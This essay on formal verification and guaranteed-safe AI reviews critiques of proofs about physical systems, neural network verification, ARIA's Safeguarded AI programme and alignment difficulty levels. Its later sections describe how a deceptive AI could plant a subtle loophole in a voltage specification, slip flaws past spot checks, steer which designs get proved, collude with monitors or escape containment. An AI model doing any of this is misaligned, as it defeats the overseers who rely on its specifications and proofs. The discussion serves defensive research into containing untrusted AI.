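The 1 per cent has to come from evidence about the world, not from a proof, and direct evidence accumulates slowly. To be 95 per cent confident from its track record alone that a model fails on fewer than one day in a million, engineers would need about three million days without a failure, or more than 8,000 years. They can become confident in a model of a grid sooner because its equations use physics that people have tested in many other settings. But a long record can be a poor guide if conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car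 that has a good safety record until other drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively nearby.

### Provable safety down to the hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a stronger claim, that mathematical proof is the only way to control AI more capable than people. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro both later helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want proofs to cover hardware as well as software. A chip would run only programs that came with a proof that they met its safety rules, and DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar rules. Terrorists who wanted to spread an AI-designed virus would then be blocked at several points, because the design program, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof.

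The plan mostly excludes neural networks from powerful deployed systems, because the networks' inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy example. A network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned the learned algorithm into Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

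Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, and they base this on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem shows that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But a "model" in Gödel's theorem is any mathematical structure that fits the axioms. Suppose the axioms leave out a hospital's backup generator. In some structures that fit them, the hospital loses power, so no proof exists, even though the real hospital is safe. And if the axioms leave out a transformer's temperature, there may be a proof that the grid is safe when it isn't.

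In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. AI has since become good at both. If they were right, the main technical barrier is mostly gone.

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the physical world, and that they won't give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40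 per cent.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

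Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Dickson points to a Google project that took several years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

A proof also doesn't show that the machine being used is the one it describes. To check a DNA synthesiser, an inspector would have to take it apart and compare its circuits with the design, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous inspections.

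In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter objected that nobody had proposed simulating a whole body to check DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested the narrower goal of a synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Omohundro proposed that the machine accept only sequences digitally signed by an official organisation that has judged them safe. A proof that the machine rejects unsigned sequences needs a model of the machine and of the ways people might tamper with it, but not of human biology. Experts still have to decide which sequences to sign, though, and the proof can't correct their mistakes.

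Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of the forces and particles in everyday life. Another commenter replied that people can't use it to predict even how water freezes without experiments to help them choose the right approximations. This objection matters for level 4 world models, which need a proof for every step from basic physics to the behaviour of a whole machine.

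Agustin, another commenter, pointed out that a guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability of failure that is above zero. Dickson replied that for the threats people care about most, the limit would need to be very close to zero. That is convincing when an attacker can keep trying. If a synthesiser has a 1 per cent chance of making a pathogen each time someone tries to trick it, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. But a proved limit of 1 per cent a year could be very useful for an ordinary grid fault.

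Both sides expected AI to get better at theorem proving. Omohundro relayed a forecast that it would reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, which turned out to be too cautious. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with modelling. Both would therefore have predicted the proofs of 2026, so those proofs don't settle the dispute.

### Working with an imperfect model

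The original proposals and the replies to Dickson describe four ways to make model errors less dangerous. The simplest is to use a conservative model, which allows for more than engineers expect. If demand normally rises by at most 5 megawatts before the controller can act, the model could allow for a rise of 8. The controller would then have to keep 8 megawatts in reserve, which costs more but lowers the chance that demand rises by more than the model allows.

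Engineers can also require the proof to hold in many models. If they have 20 models of how a heatwave affects the grid, a controller proved safe in all of them will be safe on the real grid as long as at least one model is adequate. The improvement may be small, however, because models based on the same data and theories tend to share the same errors.

Monitoring the real system against the model, with a backup controller ready, makes a wrong model less likely to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that permission to operate could expire after a fixed time unless someone verifies the system again, so each proof would cover only a short period. Monitoring works if there is time to react, as when a voltage drifts over several minutes, but it would not help with a pathogen that has already left the laboratory.

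The last approach is to keep the task narrow. A commenter on Dickson's post gave the example of ACAS X, a collision-warning system for aircraft. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the system is now in use. The proof is about moving aircraft as well as code, so it is a partial answer to Dickson's claim that no such guarantees exist for physical systems. But the proof assumes that the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, and the researchers relied on simulations for cases it didn't cover.

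All four approaches become weaker when something is searching for the model's mistakes. Omohundro compared formal safety rules to the design rules for bridges, which have worked well for a long time. A critic replied that those rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this is why proofs need to cover every attack that a specified class of adversaries could make.

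An AI can cause the same problem without aiming for a collapse. Suppose a controller chooses among 1,000 plans, and the model wrongly classifies one dangerous plan as safe. A controller choosing at random would pick that plan one time in 1,000 on average. But if the plan scores best because the model leaves out the danger, a controller that picks the best-scoring plan will choose it every time. The chance of acting on a model error therefore depends on how hard the AI searches, and an estimate from ordinary operation may be far too low.

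Attackers can also exploit physical effects that the model leaves out. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until nearby cells change their contents. A proof about the software assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there, so it doesn't cover this attack. Engineers could add the electrical behaviour of the memory to the model, as Omohundro suggests, but they have to know about the effect first.

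### What can engineers prove about a neural network?

A neural network is a very long formula. It multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer after layer. The most common function in verification research is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

Researchers have mostly studied local robustness. A network is locally robust around a picture it classifies correctly if changing each pixel by up to some small amount ε never changes the answer. To prove this, a verifier calculates a range that is certain to contain each output.

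*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer calculates *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which are both between −2 and 2. The next layer adds *y*₁ and *y*₂ to get 2*x*₁, which is also between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each value gives a wider range for this sum, from −4 to 4. A better method, CROWN, gives the correct range because it tracks how each value depends on the original inputs. If the output must stay below 3, CROWN can prove that it does, but the range-only method can't.

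When the ranges are still too wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as whether the input to a particular ReLU is negative. With *n* ReLUs, there can be up to 2^*n* cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no method is fast on every network.

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools and still call such verification an open problem. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers also had to deal with rounding. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round, so an input close to the limit can break the specification on one computer and meet it on another. So even the network's weights are not quite a perfect model of the running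 system.

The largest networks in this research are still small or simple. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof of one property of an image classifier that distinguishes 100 kinds of object. They also calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. Large language models have many layers, and the bounds tend to widen with each layer.

Researchers working on language models have begun with individual parts. Attention is the mechanism that determines which words a model draws on, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves facts about it that hold for all small changes to an input. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies tools that translate a model's internal activity into features people can understand. In one example, slightly rewording a request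 about growing a pathogen changed the features to ones that suggested workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff then calculated certified limits on how far such tools can deviate from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. Even after they retrained one of the tools to be more faithful, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would remain after a change of wording. This was partly because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

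### Shorter proofs through understanding

If researchers know how a network works, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 tiny language models trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, which is few enough to test them all. The models worked by attending most to the largest number and copying it. The table compares the average results of three proofs.

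| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check the model's main parts separately | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use a fuller explanation of how the parts work | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times fewer calculations than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation it relies on leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to cover the case where these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

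The problem grows with the number of layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound on the error that builds up when a simpler description replaces the model's internal activity. The error after each layer is at most *K* times the previous error, plus a new error, where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2^12 − 1), or about 41. The real error might be tiny, but the bound doesn't rule out an error as large as 41.

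Before that work, people had to write a separate proof by hand for each model and task. The new method could in principle produce proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity in many layers with one set of features. In tests on small language models that write simple stories, it gave useful limits for single layers but no useful limits for a whole model.

### Certificates

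An engineer can sometimes prove limits on a system's behaviour without predicting it step by step. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its total energy never changes, so its starting energy limits how far it can move. A Lyapunov function plays a similar role for a controlled system. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If such a function exists, the system can't drift away from the target.

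Let *x* be the difference between a grid's frequency and its normal value, in hertz. Suppose a controller removes a fifth of the difference every second, so that the next value is 0.8*x*. Then *V*(*x*) = *x*² is a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks to 0.64*x*² each second. Suppose changes in demand can also push the frequency up or down by up to 0.04 hertz each second. If the difference is at most 0.2, the next one is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.2. A frequency that starts within 0.2 hertz of normal therefore stays within that limit for ever, if the model is right. The limit works like a loop invariant in a proof about software.

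For more complicated systems, researchers may not know which function to use, but they can train a neural network to act as the function. A verifier searches for a state where the function does not decrease. If it finds one, training continues with that state as a new example. Once the verifier proves that no such state exists, the network can serve as a certificate.

Like a proof, a certificate is easier to check than to find. There are infinitely many possible functions, and most fail somewhere, but checking one only means testing a fixed condition. That takes one line of algebra for *x*², but it can be a large verification problem for a neural certificate. If a checker divides the range of each variable into 100 parts, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Verifiers that split only the difficult regions do better, but the number of regions can still grow very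 quickly as variables are added. Common test cases are small, such as a pendulum with two variables or a drone with about a dozen.

Certificates also make it possible to use a network that nobody can verify. A small program can stand between the network and the grid and use the world model to predict the effect of each command. If a command could take the frequency more than 0.2 hertz from normal, the program blocks it and the simple controller acts instead. The proof must then cover the blocking program, the simple controller and the world model, but not the network. For a grid, this looks much more practical than verifying a large network.

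### Where better provers help

Making proofs easier to produce can indirectly make world models safer. Engineers have often had to simplify a model until they could prove something about it. With a better prover, they can keep more detail, allow wider ranges of values and cover more combinations of equipment failures, all of which lower the chance that the model is inadequate. But a theorem can become false if its assumptions are too weak. For example, if demand could jump by any amount, no reserve would be large enough to meet it.

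Failed proofs are useful too. If a prover can't show that a hospital keeps its power without assuming that a generator starts within ten seconds, engineers know they have to test the generator. But the prover can find only gaps that the model can represent. If the equations don't include temperature, it can't detect that a transformer might overheat.

Provers could also write the proofs about neural networks that researchers used to write by hand for each model, or verify code that replaces a network. But some of a network's behaviour may have no simple explanation, and provers can't find a short proof if none exists. Replacing a network with code may also lose too much capability. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that relying on it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

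Theorem proving does little to help people measure the state of the world, confirm that a machine matches its design or discover effects like Rowhammer. Those tasks need instruments, inspections and experiments. AI may speed them up, but its record in mathematics is weak evidence of that, because no program can check a model of a city's power demand or a human cell the way Lean checks a proof.

A grid and a general-purpose assistant differ most when the model has to include people. A proof about the grid can be useful even if it assumes nothing about households' electricity use except that it stays under a limit. If a proof about an assistant assumed nothing about how users react to advice, almost any answer could lead to harm, and only an assistant that stayed silent would pass. A useful proof would have to rule out some reactions, and nobody can model people reliably enough to know which.

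## Is there time to build guaranteed-safe systems?

There is probably time to build guaranteed-safe versions of some narrow systems, such as a firewall or a grid controller. It is much less likely that every powerful AI system will have such guarantees before people depend on it. The British programme that aimed for this no longer plans on it. AI progress has made proofs easier to produce but has also shortened the time available.

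### Two dates

A guarantee prevents the most harm if the tools, world models and specifications are good enough to use before someone starts using AI that needs them.

The operator of a power grid decides when to deploy a new controller. If the proof is late, the old controller keeps running, and the only harm is a delay in the benefits. There is a race to finish the proof only when someone else chooses the deployment date. A company that wants to release a general-purpose model might not wait for a proof, and an attacker certainly won't.

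Better AI brings forward both the arrival of dangerous AI and the date when guaranteed-safe systems are ready, because a model that helps engineers prove theorems can also help researchers build the next model. Suppose that dangerous AI is 10 years away, and that guaranteed-safe systems need 6 years of technical work, then 2 years for people to review, approve and install them. The table shows what happens if AI makes all the technical work four times faster, including the research that leads to dangerous AI. In the last row, the technical work on guarantees takes no time.

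| Case | Guarantees ready | Dangerous AI deployed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years early |
| All technical work 4 times faster | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year late |
| Same, but technical work on guarantees is instant | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months early |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever part of the preparation depends on people and doesn't speed up. Even if proofs took no time, the margin would be smaller than it was before AI accelerated anything.

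### The gatekeeper plan of 2024

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million, has had to deal with this race directly. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed using the most capable AI models to build "gatekeepers", which would let an autonomous system operate only within agreed limits. Developers would adapt a leading model for three jobs:

- AI assistants would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would audit every change.
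- A prover would look for evidence that the system's chance of causing harm was below a set limit, and a formally verified checker would check that evidence.
- A training process would produce a neural network that the prover could verify.

The prover could be far more capable than people, but the assistants would stay at roughly human level. One sample specification requires the controller to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

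The programme would first show that this worked in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use could be worth billions of pounds. More broadly, Dalrymple hoped that these demonstrations would produce a worldwide scientific consensus, and that countries and companies would then agree to use the most powerful AI only with such guarantees. That agreement would delay deployment until the guarantees were ready.

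Each party would be tempted to break the agreement and profit from unrestricted AI. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theory model to work out when they might keep to it. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In the model, cooperation could be an equilibrium if the wait was shorter than 15 years and guaranteed-safe systems meanwhile provided more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. Cheaper proofs should help meet both conditions by shortening the wait and making more guaranteed-safe products worth building.

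In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. Under the same plan, theorists would finish defining a language for world models, specifications and proofs by September 2026. Software developers would complete the platform a year later, and other teams would deliver products or real pilot projects by the end of 2027.

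### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award before choosing a winner. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now expected many of the capabilities a dedicated team would have developed "to come online soon by default". That made such a team seem much less valuable. He thought ARIA would probably have turned down every applicant anyway.

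The programme turned instead to tools that any capable model could use, and broadened them to cover software and hardware as well as physical control systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also wanted results sooner, because he expected AI to change society sooner, and engineers can test and improve software faster than physical infrastructure.

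ARIA plans to release the tools openly, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use them to train new models. He called this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. But training a model to write verified programs may also make it better at programming and reasoning in general. ARIA's programme could then bring forward both the readiness date and the deployment date.

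ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, and its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more discouraging reason for this change. The round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might keep high-risk models from the public, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had proved that assumption false.

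### The new aim

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirmed that the £18 million had gone to tools and judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Grids and other physical systems remain a later goal, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

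ARIA offered £20 million for the cybersecurity work. Under its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six teams would each receive about £2.5–3.5 million to build and verify usable software. They would work in eight-week cycles. A team would spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group would attack it for a week, and the team would use the last week to study the results and choose a new target. The short cycles would let ARIA set harder targets as AI improves.

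Formal proofs suit cybersecurity because an attacker who can only send data to a program needs the program to do something its designers didn't intend. A proof that rules out all such behaviour leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. This argument doesn't cover attacks that trick employees or tamper with software before delivery. ARIA estimates that attacks on software alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs wouldn't prevent most of that cost.

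The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, in mid-November the successful teams were still to be announced "in the coming months" and the call was still open to new applicants. A team that started on time could complete at most eight cycles before the work ends in November 2027.

### Did AI progress help the programme or set it back?

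On one reading, AI companies did part of the programme's work. ARIA's decision to rely on general-purpose models soon worked for finding proofs, and spending £18 million on a separate prover would probably have been a waste. Within a year, Claude had proved that the compiled code of 123 libraries wouldn't crash, and other agents had verified the encryption library behind Signal. The cybersecurity call had invited teams to verify proof checkers, and Breitner and Claude produced a Lean kernel with a consistency proof that same year.

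However, the cancelled work covered more than finding proofs. The non-profit was also supposed to develop AI that helps experts build world models, ways to train neural networks that a prover can verify, and a process for deciding which risks are acceptable. The theorem-proving results of 2026 are weak evidence on whether general-purpose models will supply these by default. ARIA still funds research on several of these problems, but no longer funds one organisation to combine the solutions into a complete workflow.

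The other reading is that progress set back the original aim. The 2024 plan depended on an agreement to wait, and both directors came to doubt that one would be reached in time. Dalrymple took the stronger position, arguing in a July podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), that global coordination around the safe use of AI is no longer plausible, though he still considers proofs and the tools for checking them essential. A better prover can't replace that agreement, because a company that never agreed to use a gatekeeper can release its model without one.

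Dropping the physical applications was a loss too. A pilot on a real grid would have tested whether engineers can build a world model that operators trust, which is one of the least certain parts of guaranteed-safe AI. A firewall can be very useful without testing this, since its world model mostly describes computers and network messages.

Dalrymple may have moved away from guaranteed-safe AI partly because he thinks other methods are more likely to work than he once did, so his change of direction doesn't show that he considers the approach hopeless. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even without further progress on alignment. He has since started his own alignment initiative, according to the Center for Humane Technology.

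Both readings are right about different parts of the programme. AI progress made the prover cheaper and better than ARIA could have, but it also gave less reason to expect everyone to wait until the rest was ready. The gain probably outweighs the setback for a single firewall or grid, but the setback matters more for the hope of controlling all powerful AI through gatekeepers.

### How much time is left?

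Forecasts of when AI will match the best human researchers differ by more than a decade. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within two to three years, according to a June interview summarised in Reed (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He previously expected this to take longer, and changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

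The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a debate that Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

| Forecast | Approximate date | Time after ARIA's programme ends |
|---|---|---|
| Irving: superintelligence could arrive | mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 6 to 18 months |
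| Patel: AI matches the best AI researchers | late 2028 | 1 year |
| Erdil: full automation (median) | 2040 | 12 years |

These forecasts are about different events, and none of them predicts the deployment date. Dalrymple's 15-year limit, counted from early 2024, runs out in early 2039, which is just early enough if Erdil's median is right. But if Irving or Patel is right, guarantees for powerful AI would have to be ready within a year or two of the first products that ARIA originally planned.

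A lot of work remains. In September 2026, when the language for world models and specifications was originally due, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described it as an intended output, though some of the theory projects had already closed. Ammann also wants infrastructure that lets many agents build and check very large proofs in parallel, support for certificates about neural controllers, and better ways for people to examine specifications. Even if all of this is finished in 2027, somebody will still have to write and test a world model for each new use.

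AI could speed up much of that work, and groups outside the programme are already closing some gaps. In May, ARIA warned that processor behaviour is typically described only in ambiguous documents hundreds of pages long, which makes precise proofs about compiled programs difficult. By November, other groups had used formal models of RISC-V, Arm and x86 processors in such proofs. Those models cover only what each proof needed, but they suggest that the technical work on software could be ready within a few years. A guarantee for a general-purpose assistant would also need models of people, and there has been no comparable progress on those.

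In cybersecurity, it is already too late for verified software to prevent every AI-assisted attack. ARIA's call cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. But each verified component that replaces a vulnerable one still helps. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in SoTA Letters, Ammann compares the task of replacing vulnerable software to preparing computers for the year 2000, except that nobody knows the date of the crisis.

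### Adoption and re-verification

A system with a finished proof protects nobody until people install it. In the same letter, Ammann points out that organisations already have a backlog of known security fixes, partly because old equipment makes changes difficult. Attackers can use the flaws until the fixes are in place, and attackers don't need anyone's approval to adopt a better model.

ARIA therefore favours components that operators can add without redesigning the rest of the system. A verified gateway in front of an old grid controller could block malicious connections without any change to the controller. Replacing the controller would take longer, since the operator would first have to compare the world model with the real grid, train staff and probably satisfy a regulator. Because technical success alone won't make anyone safer, in its cybersecurity call ARIA also considers how each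 team plans to get its work used.

Updates can make this delay permanent. Suppose a company releases a new version of an AI system every two months, each with a new specification that people need three months to review. Even if an AI finds the proof in an hour, the company will have released a newer version before the review ends. Customers who insist on a reviewed version will always be at least three months behind. A grid operator can probably accept that, but a company competing to offer the best general-purpose assistant may not. Faster AI progress makes the problem worse if developers release new versions more often and review still takes three months.

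Re-verification is much quicker when the specification and the world model stay the same, as they might for a firewall that follows a stable standard. Similarly, a grid operator could use a small verified program to block unsafe commands from an AI, and engineers could then replace the AI without redoing the proof.

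## In which difficulty worlds do cheap proofs help?

Cheap proofs help in most difficulty worlds, but for different reasons. In easy worlds, they mainly protect people from honest mistakes and from attackers. In hard worlds, they let people use the work of an AI that may be trying to deceive them, but only on tasks where people can write or check the specification and the world model themselves. Cheap proofs are probably most valuable when people can't trust the most capable AI but can still contain it.

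### Two scales of difficulty

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, so some researchers plan for several possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are mostly enough, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful AI.

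*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) gives a finer scale. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, if nobody gives the AI a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI feedback for unusual cases |
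| 4 | Methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Supervision methods that AI systems have helped to improve |
| 6 | Supervision that also looks inside the AI for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained AI, to learn why it misbehaves |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI behaves in new situations |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
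| 10 | Nothing |

Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence that an AI is safe, because Martin assumes that an AI which understands its situation and earns perfect human ratings has probably learned to produce what the raters want to see. From level 7, AI systems routinely defeat oversight, including tools that examine their internal activity. People can still contain them at level 7, but at level 8 AI suddenly becomes much better at strategy and escapes all control.

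When deciding how to use proofs, it makes sense to call levels 1 to 3 easy, 4 to 6 intermediate and 7 to 10 hard. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a later article about the same scale, adds that verifying an AI's alignment gets harder as the level rises. Checking a formal proof doesn't get harder in the same way, because the kernel applies the same rules whatever the prover's goals are.

### Where guaranteed-safe AI was meant to fit

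Guaranteed-safe AI was meant to get useful work out of an AI whose goals might be bad, not to give an AI good goals. Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* describes the approach as intended for AI systems more capable than those that could significantly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm. But these systems can't discover new physical principles by computation alone and then exploit them.

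An AI in this range might manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself off its developer's computers or improve itself through its own research. Ammann compares the approach to AI control, a research field that also tries to contain and use powerful AI without trusting it. The upper limit matters because a more capable AI might discover, before people do, a physical effect that is missing from the world model.

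Guaranteed-safe AI has a role up to level 7 on Martin's scale. The approach requires that people be able to contain the AI, but not that the AI be honest.

### Easy worlds

In an easy world, an AI that writes a specification honestly tries to express what people want. Engineers could let it draft the specification, the world model and the proof, and then check the drafts for misunderstandings. Suppose it writes 1,000 rules for a power grid and makes mistakes in 20 of them, scattered at random. Reviewers who check 100 rules at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. They would then know to check the rest.

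If alignment is easy, AI is already unlikely to turn against people, so proofs would do little to prevent that. They would still catch programming errors and protect software from attackers. Martin points out that misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is, since an AI that does what its user wants will also obey a criminal. A proof that software is free of a whole class of bugs helps only defenders, while AI that finds bugs can help attackers just as much.

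Time is also less of a problem, because operators could start with unverified AI and add verified components as they become ready. But some dangers of an easy world don't depend on errors. Companies might train AI to pursue crude goals, such as raising a share price, and proving that the AI meets that kind of goal wouldn't make anyone safer.

### Intermediate worlds

In an intermediate world, powerful AI tends to become deceptive, but people can detect or prevent this if they work hard enough. Proofs can take over part of the supervision. Suppose an AI writes the program that guards its own weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of it. Given a proof that the program releases the weights only to approved accounts, a supervisor can concentrate on the specification and the model of the computer, instead of having to recognise any hidden weakness in perhaps 10,000 lines of code.

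In a discussion of Ammann's essay, one commenter called better software security valuable but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the two are connected, because a developer might use a well-behaved AI to reduce the danger from other AI, and someone who stole a copy could defeat that plan. This reply is convincing for an intermediate world, where people can solve the alignment problem given enough time. Secure software could give them more time by making it harder for people to steal an AI and for an AI to escape.

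Proofs would do less to speed up alignment research itself. At level 5, people rely on AI to help invent better supervision methods, and much of that work is experimental. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that alignment will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. Lean can check a theorem about a training method, but researchers would still have to test whether the method works on a real model.

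People could also use one AI to criticise a specification that another AI wrote, but this works only if the two don't collude. According to the essay, published in March 2026, perhaps the most important good news in AI safety was that models had shown no very significant scheming or collusion, so people could use them to monitor each other. If models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

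Ammann makes a similar assumption about ARIA's programme. People can use AI for formal methods without trusting it blindly, but how much it helps still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme therefore keeps checking whether to expect leading models to remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

When a guarantee arrives matters most in a world of intermediate difficulty, because there is a solution to wait for. Verified software for narrow jobs could plausibly arrive in time, even on fairly short timelines. A guarantee for a general-purpose assistant probably couldn't, so other alignment methods would have to work for that kind of system.

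### What people can safely ask a deceptive AI

In a hard world, people have to assume that any very capable AI may be deceiving them. They can still ask it for proofs, as long as they use a trusted statement, a sandbox and several checkers.

Nothing similar protects a specification. Suppose engineers ask a deceptive AI to write a rule that keeps household voltage close to 230 volts, and it proposes that the average over each hour must be at least 216. It plausibly explains that averaging ignores harmless measurement errors. But if the voltage stays at 230 for 59 minutes and drops to zero for one, the average is still 226. The AI could then correctly prove that its controller obeys the rule, and the controller could still black out a city for a minute every hour.

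Spot checks are much weaker against deliberate flaws than against honest mistakes. If a deceptive AI plants one flaw among 1,000 rules, reviewers who check 100 at random will miss it nine times out of ten. They may do worse, because the AI can put the flaw in the rule they are least likely to understand.

The world model has the same weakness. Engineers can test the assumptions written into it, but they may never notice what the AI left out. Asking the AI whether anything is missing doesn't solve the problem, because it can say no even when something is.

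Engineers can still safely use some of the AI's help with specifications. If it describes a case in which the voltage rule permits a minute without power, they can do the arithmetic and see that the rule is wrong. But if it reports no loophole, they can't take that as evidence that none exists. The table applies this distinction to other requests.

| Request | What people can use | What they can't rely on |
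|---|---|---|
| Prove this theorem | A proof that the checkers accept | A claim that no proof exists |
| Find a loophole in this specification | An example that people can judge | A claim that there are no loopholes |
| Write a specification | Rules that people fully understand | Rules that they accept because the AI explained them well |
| Write a world model | Assumptions that engineers can test | The model's completeness |

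An AI prover that can't get a false theorem accepted can still influence what engineers build by choosing which true theorems to prove. If engineers submit ten controller designs and the AI returns a proof for only one, they may build that one. The AI may have chosen it for a weakness that the world model leaves out. Engineers could reduce this danger by choosing the design before they ask for a proof and by trying several provers.

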